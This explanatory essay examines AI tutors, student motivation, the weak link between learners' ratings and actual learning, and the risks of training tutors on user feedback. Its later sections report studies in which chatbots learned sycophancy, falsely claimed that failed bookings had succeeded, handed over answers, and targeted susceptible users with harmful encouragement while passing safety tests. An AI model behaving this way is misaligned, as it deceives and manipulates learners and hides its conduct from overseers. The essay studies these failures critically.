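An AI tutor can't change what students want if they don't use it. In 2024, Sal Khan, whose organisation Khan Academy makes the AI tutor Khanmigo, called AI tutoring the biggest positive transformation education had ever seen. By April 2026, he was saying it had been a non-event for many students, as Cardoso-Silva notes in *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* (2026). The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* describes randomised trials in which 355 primary-school pupils used an AI reading tutor, alone or with support from a human tutor. The results suggest that getting children to use such tools at all may be much harder than schools assume.

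Many people fear that students who use AI tutors will stop wanting to read. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested this with 334 university students in a laboratory in Berlin. The students had 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook before a test in which they earned money for correct answers. One group had only the text, another could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes. Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. The third group's smaller gain could have been due to chance.

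Students who had the tutor from the start read for an average of 5.7 minutes before messaging it, so they did not abandon the text at once. But Fischer and colleagues report no other reading times, and the students may have read very little after that. They were also in a cubicle with no other websites or phone calls, and they had a paid test coming up. A student at home late in the term has more reason to skip the reading. The experiment had no follow-up, so it can't show whether using a tutor makes students less willing to read over time.

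Lee (2026), in *Who Benefits, and When?*, followed only 23 pupils, all in one third-grade class, as they used an AI-based maths program for a semester. The program chose problems to suit each child and included games and quests. The pupils rated their interest in maths on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.38 at the start, 3.60 after a month and 3.46 at the end of the semester, about four months in. The rise in the first month was larger than chance would easily explain, but the final average was too close to the starting one to count as a change. The children who were least interested at the start showed no reliable change at any point.

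The program seems to have triggered an interest and failed to maintain it. One boy, Jake, said, "I liked math class because I could play games." If he liked the games, his interest would naturally fade as they became familiar. Fischer and colleagues mention a similar 2017 study, in which Luke Fryer and colleagues found that students' interest in language exercises with a chatbot dropped sharply after the first session. Novelty may have mattered less for Rachael, who had missed a good deal of school maths. The program took her back to first-grade problems until she could follow her teacher again. She said she now felt confident, and a pupil who can follow the lessons has a reason to stay interested after the games have become dull.

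With one class and no comparison group, Lee can't show that the program caused either the rise or the fall. Children may simply be more cheerful about school in the first month than in the fourth. Still, a company that had surveyed this class after a month could truthfully have advertised that children's interest in maths rose while they used its program.

A tutor might do better by starting from something a student already loves. Kulkarni and Chu asked 14 human tutors to teach a topic through a student's hobby, to learn how an AI tutor should do it. One tutor introduced a theory of human needs, usually drawn as a pyramid, with a "triangle of clicking good pictures". Another explained memory through gardening. Students said the hobby made the lesson easier to approach and kept them interested. Tutors who knew little about the hobby sometimes struggled to find a good example, which should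 be less of a problem for a language model.

In Hidi and Renninger's terms, these tutors used a well-developed interest in one thing to trigger an interest in another. Kulkarni and Chu did not test whether the second interest survived without the first. Each pair met for one lesson of about half an hour, and no group was taught without the hobby. We therefore can't tell from their study whether the boy who does percentages about football tables would come to like percentages themselves.

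Lepper's techniques may also work less well when a student thinks they come from a machine. Vu and colleagues had 27 computer-science students chat with two tutors, one labelled human and the other AI. The same person played both and used Lepper's techniques in each role. The students rated the two about equally, once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made. But in interviews, eleven students questioned whether an AI could really care about them. Vu and colleagues describe earlier work in which some students discounted praise they thought came from a computer, because they assumed it praised everybody. A child who believes her tutor is pleased with her may work harder to please it, but an AI tutor may not be able to rely on students believing this.

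A study at a sixth-form college (ages about 16 to 18) comes nearer to measuring what students want. In *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*, Ennion (2025) gave 150 students eight maths questions that were meant to be too hard for them, and randomly assigned each student help from a human teacher, an AI tutor or the open internet. The students could stop whenever they liked, so the number of questions they tried measures perseverance. Afterwards they chose how difficult they would like imaginary future questions to be, which shows whether they had come to seek or avoid challenges. Ennion was just beginning the analysis in August 2025, and no results appear to have come out since. The experiment covers only a single session, but Ennion hopes to follow it with a longer study.

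### Lasting change, and for whom

The best evidence that teaching can durably change what students prefer comes from Istanbul, because schools were randomly chosen to teach the course and real gifts were at stake. Even there, the change lasted beyond the first year or so in only some of the children. The Chinese textbooks' effects lasted at least as long, but were mostly on what students believed. The brochures changed which courses teenagers took, perhaps by influencing their parents. None of these studies followed a student who was indifferent to a subject and came to love it for its own sake, which is what Mina's guiding tutor might hope to achieve. Many people can describe this happening to them, but researchers have not shown that a particular method brings it about.

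The methods with lasting effects had little in common with streaks. Pupils in Istanbul imagined Zeynep's two futures in the story of the time machine. Other students studied one set of ideas for three years, or got comments from the Help Tutor on how they asked for help until they asked differently. These methods took weeks or years, and apart from the Help Tutor, people did most of the work. An AI tutor could plausibly lead a class through the time machine story, but the children in Istanbul heard it from a teacher they saw every day and argued about it with their friends.

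Different students benefited in different experiments. The relevance essays helped those who expected to fail, while the effect of the patience lessons lasted in those who were already doing well. In Lee's class, the children with the least interest in maths did not become more interested. A tutor that raised average interest could therefore fail to help the pupils a school most wants to reach, and the average would not show this.

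Experiments have not yet shown whether AI tutors can cause a lasting change in what students want. A good trial would randomly assign whole schools to use a tutor for a year. Six months after students stopped using it, researchers would check whether they picked up maths problems when they were free to do something else, and later whether they chose the subject when they could drop it. The trial would need thousands of students, because a study of a few classes could easily miss effects as small as those in China, which would still matter across a country. It would also take about three years, and by then the company would probably have replaced the tutor several times.

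## Whether learners' ratings track what they learn

A company that makes an AI tutor is unlikely to wait three years for a trial like that. But it can ask students to rate the tutor every evening, and those ratings would be a convenient substitute if high ones meant that students were learning.

Suppose Mina gives her tutor five stars after an hour on quadratics. She may have enjoyed the hour, felt that she learned a lot, or actually learned a lot. Someone could check the last by giving her new equations to solve without help. The three often go together, but not always. Students can enjoy a lesson while knowing they learned nothing, or leave a clear lecture sure they understood it and then get stuck on the first problem at home. Mina knows better than anyone whether she enjoyed the hour, but her feeling of having learned is a guess about her own memory and skill, and it may be wrong.

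### Why harder practice can teach more

In 1994 the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower and less accurate but help people remember or use the material later. The usual examples are testing oneself, spacing sessions days apart, and mixing types of problems.

If all twelve of Mina's equations need the same method, she chooses it once and then just repeats the steps. She gets most of them right and feels good about it. If her tutor mixes in problems that need other methods, she has to work out which one to use each time, as she will in the exam. She makes more mistakes and may think she has got worse at maths.

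Students can also misjudge how much they learn by testing themselves. In an experiment published in 2006, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had some students read a passage four times, while others read it once and then tried three times to recall it. The rereaders remembered more five minutes later and were more confident that they would remember the passage in a week. But a week later, the students who had practised recalling it remembered more. A passage is easy to read for the fourth time, and students can mistake that ease for knowledge. The Psychonomic Society's *Avoiding illusions of learning* uses the term "illusion of learning" for cases where a method raises students' estimates of what they have learned more than it raises what they know.

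### Physics lessons at Harvard

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested whether students notice the difference in a real classroom. They randomly split 149 students in two Harvard physics courses into two groups for two lessons. In the first lesson, on static equilibrium, one group listened while an instructor explained and solved sample problems. The other group tried the same problems in small teams before seeing the same solutions. For the second lesson, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Both groups had the same slides and handouts, and a colleague who had not seen them wrote the tests.

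At the end of each lesson, the students rated it and then took the test. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active lesson than after the lecture, but their feeling of having learned was 0.56 standard deviations lower. They had misjudged their own learning, not just disliked the work. The survey combined four statements, including "I enjoyed this lecture", as The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning* notes, but the result was almost the same when Deslauriers and colleagues used only the statement about having learned a great deal.

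In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 called the active lessons disjointed and 14 described frustration or confusion. They seem to have taken the effort as a sign that they were learning badly. The smoothness of the lectures probably made them overestimate how much they were learning. Students who knew more physics beforehand judged their learning more accurately. This is a problem for relying on learners' ratings of a tutor, since people mostly use one for subjects they don't yet know well.

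Low ratings are not a sign of good teaching either. Deslauriers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Students expected to remember less from the unclear lecturer but remembered just as much. The poor delivery made the lesson feel worse without teaching them more. A difficulty is desirable only if students can overcome it and their effort goes into what they are trying to learn.

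The Harvard experiment covered one lesson by each method and tested students minutes later. Other students have reported similar feelings about whole courses. According to *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based classes. The students in the active classes were also slightly less likely to think the material useful or important. This is only an association, but if the teaching method caused the difference, a method that teaches more could also make students value the subject less.

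Students may be able to learn to interpret their discomfort better. At the start of a later physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining the Harvard results, and at the end of the semester 75% of the students said this had made them view active lessons more favourably. There was no comparison group, and the students knew what their instructor hoped to hear. A company could also abuse such an explanation by telling students that an unpleasant lesson is a good one and then dismissing every complaint. Deslauriers and colleagues also recommend giving a test early in the course, which is the better safeguard because students can then see for themselves whether their effort is helping them learn.

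### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) followed students through several courses at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Everyone taking introductory calculus sits the same exams, and each professor marks one question for the whole year group, so a lenient marker can't give his own class an advantage. Students must then take further maths and engineering courses that build on calculus, however bad their first professor was.

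Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor improved students' results in calculus and in later courses, then compared both estimates with students' evaluations of the professors. Professors whose students did well in calculus tended to get better evaluations, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), but those whose students did well in later courses tended to get worse ones, with a correlation of −0.31. The professor whose students did worst in the later courses had the sixth-best evaluations.

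Students of the more experienced and better-qualified professors tended to do worse in calculus but better afterwards. Carrell and West can only speculate why. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and perhaps the less experienced ones taught more closely to it, while the others spent time on ideas that became useful a year later.

A professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's results by only about 5% of a standard deviation. Still, simply replacing ratings with tests may not be enough, because the calculus exam in this study was no better than the evaluations at identifying the professors who helped students later. The Harvard test, given minutes after the lesson, might have had the same weakness.

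### Ninety-seven studies of ratings and exam results

For decades, many researchers thought that ratings were a fairly good guide to learning. Their main evidence came from courses taught in parallel classes, where different instructors follow the same syllabus and their students take the same exam. If the classes that rate their instructors highly also do better in the exam, the ratings probably reflect how much students learned. In *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981), Peter Cohen pooled results from 68 such courses and found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam results, so ratings would account for about 18% of the variation in results between classes.

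Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that tiny studies had inflated this figure. When a study compares only five classes, chance can produce almost any correlation. Two studies of that size from 1953 found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. Journals are also more likely to publish a striking result than a dull one. Across 97 studies, the average correlation was 0.23, and it fell to about 0.12 after correction for small-study bias. For the 34 studies that adjusted for students' earlier knowledge or ability, the corrected estimates ranged from −0.06 to 0.08.

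They conclude that ratings and learning "are not related". The 34 better-controlled studies support this, but the estimate from all 97 suggests a weak relationship. The disagreement matters little in practice, because a correlation of 0.12 would account for less than 2% of the differences in learning between classes. That is far too little for a school to choose between two teachers based on their ratings, or a company between two versions of a tutor.

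### Two AI tutors on a robotics course

*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI tutors in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the researchers randomly assigned each student to one for three lab sessions. One tutor replied with open questions instead of direct solutions. The other focused on how students worded their prompts. If a prompt was vague or only asked for a solution, this tutor offered two better versions, and it answered once the prompt was good enough.

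In the first session, students with the questioning tutor did worse on the lab tasks. Neither group learned measurably more in the first two sessions. In the third, which 66 students attended, the questioning group gained 0.72 standard deviations more from the test before the lab to the test after it. But it had started 0.52 standard deviations behind, so it finished only about 0.2 ahead. Some of its larger gain may be low first scores returning to normal.

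The students nevertheless rated the prompt-refining tutor about half a standard deviation higher for how much it helped them learn. It was certainly less work to use, and in the third session students pasted in its suggested wording unchanged on 17 of 35 occasions. As at Harvard, the method that took more work seems to have taught students at least as much, even though it felt less effective to them.

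Brender and colleagues then let students use a version of the chatbot without either tutor's restrictions during a three-week project. Fifty-two students used it, and the researchers sorted them by what they mainly asked it for.

| Main use of the unrestricted chatbot | Students who had the questioning tutor | Students who had the prompt-refining tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the code or the ideas behind it | 13 | 4 |
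| Writing code or complete solutions | 14 | 11 |
| Finding and fixing errors | 2 | 8 |

Project teams with more students who asked for help understanding did better in an oral exam on the theory than teams with more students who mainly asked for help with errors. How students used the chatbot is also closer to evidence of what they wanted than a test score is, because they could have asked it for anything. But the numbers are small, the students were volunteers, and no group used neither tutor. The questioning tutor may therefore have encouraged students to seek understanding, or the prompt-refining tutor may have discouraged them. A company that relied on the ratings would have kept the prompt-refining tutor and missed this difference.

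### Good marks tonight and worse ones later

A tutor that gives answers can make a student's work look better while she learns less. In a school trial they reported in 2024, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared an ordinary chatbot with a version that had teaching safeguards. According to Brender and colleagues' summary, students with the unguarded chatbot did better while they could use it, but once they lost it, they did worse than students who had never had it. The safeguards reduced this harm. A student who rated the unguarded chatbot straight after practice would have seen her correct answers but not yet her test result.

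Students sometimes prefer a tutor that makes them do the work. Kellogg Insight's *Say Hello to Your New AI Study Buddy* (2026) describes a trial at Northwestern University in which Robert Bray and Sébastien Martin gave MBA students a tutor built to offer small hints rather than "blurt out the answer". Before each of 19 quizzes, Bray randomly assigned half the class to do the optional homework with this tutor and the other half to do it with standard ChatGPT. About 47% of students reported a very positive experience with the tutor, compared with 26% for ChatGPT, and 40% found the tutor very helpful, compared with 30% for ChatGPT.

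But the two groups did not differ meaningfully in their average quiz scores, the time they spent on homework or the number of questions they tried. Students could use ChatGPT in the quizzes, which may have hidden a difference in what they could do alone. And because both groups had AI, the trial doesn't show whether AI itself affected learning. Bray considers the better experience worthwhile in itself, which seems fair. If two tutors teach equally well, a school has good reason to choose the one that makes homework more pleasant, but it shouldn't take the higher rating as evidence that students are learning more.

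Positive ratings can also be so common that they no longer distinguish useful help from useless help. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) studied 885 college students training to be tutors. Some of the students could ask a language model for feedback during seven online lessons. A large majority of those who rated the feedback called it helpful, but after adjusting for which students tended to ask for it, the study found clear gains in only two lessons. It may have missed smaller gains in the other five, because few students took some of the lessons.

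### When students like what teaches them

Active teaching can also make students feel they have learned more. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment much like the Harvard one, with 146 second-year medical students in Texas. The students either heard an instructor talk through cases on high blood pressure and heart traces, or discussed the same cases in teams first. After the team sessions, they scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test and rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations higher. In the Harvard experiment, active teaching had lowered students' ratings of their own learning by the same amount.

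The medical students had already worked in teams during their first year, and each discussion lasted only a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer. They may have spent less time feeling lost than the physics students. If so, a tutor could often avoid the conflict between ratings and learning by keeping each struggle short and following it with a clear explanation.

But even in Texas, the ratings did not show who had benefited. Students in the top half of the class by first-year marks rated their learning about 0.48 standard deviations higher in the team sessions, but their scores barely changed. Nearly all the gain in scores was in the bottom half. A teacher who looked only at the class averages would have concluded that students could tell what helped them.

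Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, compared two statistics workshops in an Australian study of only 39 students. In one, students analysed data from an experiment they had just taken part in, while in the other they used ready-made data. The first workshop was associated with greater knowledge and confidence, but with neither better nor worse evaluations.

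Depending on the students and the lesson, the more effective method may be more popular, less popular or equally popular, so a company can't correct its ratings with a simple rule, such as trusting a tutor less when students like it more.

### What ratings can detect

Students can report how a tutor treated them much more accurately than how much it taught them. If a tutor responds to a 14-year-old's mistake with sarcasm, she may still do well on her next test, and the company will find out about the sarcasm only if she complains or someone reads the conversation. She also knows whether the program froze or ignored her question, and whether she was still confused when she gave up.

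A single star rating mixes all of this, so it helps to ask learners about particular things. In Cohen's review, ratings of an instructor's skill and course structure correlated more strongly with exam results than some other ratings did, although small studies may have inflated those figures too. Thomas and colleagues let learners mark the model's feedback as helpful, not helpful or incorrect. An "incorrect" mark gives a developer something specific to check, but beginners will miss some errors. A student just learning to factorise may not notice that her tutor has done it wrongly.

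Students also reveal confusion in their messages, without rating anything. In *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work*, Abrar, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) looked again at the 203 AI students who got full solutions from their chatbot more than half the time. They had a language model label each chatbot reply by its style, and the student's next message by whether she was making progress or still had the same problem. On a sample of 100, the model's labels matched human labels 82% of the time.

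Students were still stuck in their next message only 1.4% of the time after the model checked their work, compared with 8.9% after a direct answer with little explanation and 11.6% after a diagnosis of a bug. Students with stubborn bugs are more likely both to get a diagnosis and to remain stuck, so the last figure doesn't show that diagnoses confuse people. The differences between styles were also small overall, and a student who moves on happily may not have learned anything. But a message such as "I still get the same error" is good evidence that the last reply didn't work, and a tutor can act on it at once.

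### What a test score leaves out

Logan McCarty, who taught one side of the Harvard experiment, still lectures when he mainly wants to inspire people, and he lectures much more in a course on the nature of life that he teaches with a biologist for that purpose. He told The Hechinger Report that watching Roger Federer can get someone excited about tennis but won't make her a great player. By that standard, the physics students' enjoyment of lectures might have mattered more than their test scores suggest, because the test measured what they could do with fluids that day, not whether they wanted to learn more physics.

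A later and better test would still measure only what students can do. Suppose Mina and two classmates all score 82% in algebra. Mina has come to like equations because her tutor let her discover how they work. One classmate works hard because her tutor's praise has become the best part of her day, and she would be upset to learn that the tutor praises everyone. The other now hates algebra. Their scores wouldn't reveal which of these changes came about in an acceptable way, or whether Mina's new liking for equations is good for her, particularly if she has given up the violin to make time for them.

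## What a tutor learns when it is trained on learners' feedback

A company that uses learners' ratings only to compare two tutors may keep the worse one. Training a tutor on those ratings is riskier, because the tutor may learn to earn good feedback without doing what the feedback was meant to measure. This is called feedback gaming, and it can happen even if no one intends it.

### Four ways to earn Mina's stars

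Suppose Mina's tutor guides her well in September, and the company then trains it for a year on its users' star ratings.

The tutor could learn to hand over answers. Mina gives it five stars when it solves an equation and she can go to bed, and three when it asks what she would try first. The training uses these ratings and doesn't take her June exam into account.

A tutor trained on learners' feedback could become sycophantic, agreeing with learners and flattering them even when this makes it less accurate. For example, a learner named Mina writes that (x + 3)² equals x² + 9 and gets annoyed when the tutor corrects her. She gives the tutor more stars for telling her that she is thinking like a mathematician than for correcting her again.

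A tutor trained on learners' feedback could learn to treat susceptible learners differently. For example, if most students rate it lower for empty praise, but those who have told it they are hopeless at maths rate it higher, the tutor could learn to flatter those students and correct everyone else properly. A teacher who tried the tutor for an afternoon would see nothing wrong, because it would correct the teacher properly too.

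The tutor could also make Mina easier to please. After a year of short, easy problems and warm praise, she may come to prefer them and give five stars to a lesson she would have given three in September, even though the lesson is no better.

This last change is the hardest to detect. A school can test Mina without the tutor to find out whether it gives away answers, check its comments against her work to detect flattery, and compare her conversations with a classmate's to detect unequal treatment. But if the tutor has changed what she wants, her ratings rise and she sincerely approves, and would say so even in a private interview. Her ratings would also rise if the lessons had improved or if she had come to love maths, so the company can't tell from its records which has happened.

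### Williams and Carroll's simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran what seems to have been the first controlled experiment on training a language model directly on its users' approval. They started with a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. In each round, the chatbot talked with many users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies with something like a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on this feedback and used the updated version in the next round.

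There were four tasks, with about 128,000 different opening situations between them.

| Task | What earned approval from the simulated users | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage them, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| Booking a trip | Good news about the booking, which always failed out of their sight | Claim that it had succeeded, or talk them out of the trip |
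| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after making the harmful choice, such as trying smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users made that choice |
| Political questions | Agreement with their opinions | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Meta model.

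In these runs, every simulated user would reward bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for the therapy task, because many real people would think better of a chatbot that told them a hard truth. So Williams and colleagues reran that task with two kinds of user. Some had background notes implying that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and the rest had notes implying that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sound advice. It did this even when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

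The remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. They then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped more, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. On the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That is harder for a filter to catch, because a helpful assistant might ask the same thing.

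Standard tests of flattery and offensive language often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same on these tests as the original. A school that asked a company for such scores would therefore learn little about how a tutor treats its most trusting pupils.

Reading the model's reasoning would not help much either. Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its thinking before it replied, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate. But it suggests that a tutor could flatter a struggling student and produce a kind-sounding explanation for it.

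An obvious objection is that the model behaved badly because the experimenters built users who rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that these users were not typical of real people, but reply that a small minority like them is enough to produce the behaviour. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on feedback from real people taught models to mislead them about whether answers were right.

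A later experiment partly addresses the objection, because its simulated audiences were not built to prefer dishonesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Misleading or harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Many increases were small. One model misrepresented products in 2.3% of its pitches before training and 2.6% after it, and real people preferred the trained version's pitches 56% of the time. The largest increase was in the other model's social media posts, of which 1.7% contained false information before training and 4.8% after it.

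### Handing over the answer

At least one tutor has learned to give answers away because its reward was loosely specified. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor that leads groups of medical students through a patient's case, as a senior doctor does on a ward round. It is supposed to ask questions until the students work out the diagnosis. The researchers trained it with simulated students and used a second language model to score its replies. In early trials, the score depended heavily on whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, so the tutor learned to reveal it early, and the students reached it without weighing any of the evidence.

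In the final version, the score also covered the quality of the questioning, so a tutor that simply announced the diagnosis scored poorly. He and colleagues don't report how often the early versions gave the diagnosis away, so it's hard to know how strong the tendency was. A model rather than learners gave the scores, but a tired student who wanted to finish the case would probably also have rewarded the tutor for giving the diagnosis away.

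Deployed tutors do hand over answers. GPT-4o-mini did so more than half the time for students on the American AI course. But its developers had trained it to be generally helpful, and the students' ratings did not cause this behaviour. Researchers have shown in simulation that a carelessly designed reward can produce this fault, but they have not shown that learners' ratings caused it in a deployed tutor.

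### Agreement and flattery

The best evidence of training on users' approval in a deployed system comes from general chatbots. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By that Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late that night and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about a day.

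OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results and released it. The company later called that decision wrong.

The company's early assessment was that several changes in the update had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. One change was an extra reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Others concerned memory and fresher data, so we can't attribute the whole effect to that reward. The episode shows that a trial can fail to reveal flattery when it relies on the approval of the people being flattered.

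In a cleaner test, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained a model to predict which of its chatbot's replies users would mark with a heart. It used these predictions as part of the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned real users to different versions. The version that gave the predictions the most weight received 28% more hearts than the version trained without these predictions. Its tone also became bubblier, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with a third of that weight received about 10% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by only 4%.

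The chatbot also began to say goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and one user who typed gibberish got a farewell every time. The chatbot ended about half as many replies with a question, such as how else it could help. A tutor trained on hearts might learn to end a lesson warmly while the student was still confused.

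He and colleagues saw flattery in their medical tutor too. When they rewarded friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or avoided a correction after a student drew a dangerous conclusion about a patient. They fixed this by heavily penalizing any reply, however pleasant, that let such a mistake pass.

Constant approval also deprives a learner of information, as it did the security guard whose poems a chatbot praised. In *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, Compton and Nagendran (2026) argue that people learn from responses that vary with what they do. They write about social skills and offer no data, but their argument fits schoolwork well. They don't object to warmth, as long as the tutor can also respond in other ways.

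### EduFrameTrap

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, May 2026) presents EduFrameTrap, a benchmark that tests whether models give way to students who are wrong. It covers 360 common misconceptions in maths, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. In each conversation, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student presses the tutor to agree. The benchmark scores only the tutor's second reply.

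The student applies one of three kinds of pressure: she uses advanced ideas out of place, such as bringing up relativity to defend a beginner's mistake about motion; she says that her notes or her teacher agree with her; or she asks the tutor not to tell her she is wrong. She also speaks with low, medium or high confidence, which makes nine versions of each misconception. Kasneci and Kasneci used 108 of the misconceptions to refine the method and the other 252 to test two leading models of late 2025.

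| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced ideas used out of place | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| An appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| A plea not to be told she is wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Both models gave way about 14% of the time overall, but one gave way much more often to pupils who are easily hurt, and the other to pupils who have picked up some jargon. A school that saw only the totals would think the models equally good.

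Kasneci and Kasneci answer three objections. The first is that a tutor's politeness is a matter of quality, not safety, and that better instructions and ordinary accuracy tests will deal with it. They reply that students trust a tutor and often can't check what it tells them, so a false belief it confirms may last. A school would want to know about the problem whether it is classed as quality or safety. The second objection is that a tutor should often defer to the teacher, for instance by using the notation taught in class, and the third is that blunt correction can make some students give up. They accept both of these points, and count a reply as a failure only if it endorses or blurs the misconception after the student has pressed for agreement, so a gentle correction is not a failure.

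In practice, gentle correction is hard to distinguish from giving way. The same two models also acted as judges, and GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as giving way, while Claude marked 14% of them. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the 530 cases in which the judges disagreed, and found that the tutor had given way in 520. They also overturned 10 of 98 cases in which both judges had passed the reply. The total of 14% therefore depends a good deal on two people's judgment, and a stricter check of the agreed cases might raise it.

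Nobody trained the models on learners' ratings for this benchmark, so it doesn't show why they gave way. It also doesn't show whether a real student would have kept the misconception. There is good evidence that training on approval makes deployed general chatbots more flattering, but for tutors the evidence comes from simulation and from tests like this one.

### Singling out susceptible learners

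The only direct evidence that training on feedback can teach a model to pick out people it can exploit comes from a simulation in which 2% of users were exploitable. Nobody has reported this in a deployed tutor, though an ordinary check would probably miss it. Williams and colleagues point out that using paid raters offers some protection, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it. A tutor, however, may have data showing that a pupil is tired, has failed two tests and thanks it for everything.

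Unequal treatment can also arise without training on feedback. In EduFrameTrap, Claude accepted misplaced jargon 27% of the time when the student sounded unsure and 14% when she sounded very confident. GPT-5.2 showed no sizable difference. It would be unfortunate if a tutor confirmed hesitant students' mistakes most often, since they may be the least likely to check.

### Rewarding what learners do

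Some developers have tried to avoid the weaknesses of ratings by looking at what learners do next. One outcome in the Dutch trial was whether students moved on to formal exercises after talking to the tutor. They did so after 19.6% of conversations with the fixed instructions, 19.1% of those in which the trained program used the teaching strategy it scored highest, and 28.1% of those in which it sampled from several strategies. Chang and colleagues could not rule out that the higher rate was due to chance.

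More exercises might not have meant more learning. Chang and colleagues found that students who did the exercises averaged 76% after the tutor's better-scoring conversations, while the same students averaged 70% after its worse-scoring ones. The difference could be due to chance.

In practice with simulated students, the program had learned to favour asking students to explain the topic to the tutor. After learning from real conversations in the trial, it switched to a strategy called Coach, which guides students step by step and opens every reply with "a short praise or acknowledgment". Perhaps real students needed more support than the simulated ones. But a tutor that was learning to flatter students might make the same switch, and the published results aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

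Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, tried to reward curiosity in a science tutor for Chinese children aged 8 to 12. From the records of a question-and-answer service used in 14 schools, they identified features of replies that tended to come before a follow-up question from the child. These included rhetorical questions, analogies, dramatic superlatives and invitations to guess. They then trained the tutor on the reward

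R = αC + βE − γD

- C is how far the reply raises the level of thinking above that of the child's question, as judged by a language model.
- E is the score for the surface cues of curiosity.
- D is the share of the key scientific terms that the tutor gives away before the child has used them.
- α, β and γ are weights.

Wang and colleagues tested the tutor on 30 questions with a simulated child. The tutor succeeded if the child stated the main idea within four exchanges and the tutor had used none of the key terms. It succeeded on 9 questions with instructions alone, 15 after training on example conversations, and 19 after further training on C and E. When they included the penalty for giving terms away, it succeeded on only 13, and it gave terms away in 7 conversations instead of 4. They suspect the penalty made the tutor avoid scientific words it needed for good hints. With 30 questions,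 these differences are only suggestive.

So this reward seems to have improved the tutor's guidance, although it could easily have gone wrong. The tutor gets the reward for asking "Have you noticed…?" whether or not any child becomes curious. It could learn to open every reply that way, and real children might soon ignore the question. Wang and colleagues did not test the trained tutor with children, so we don't know whether it would make them more curious or just ask them more questions.

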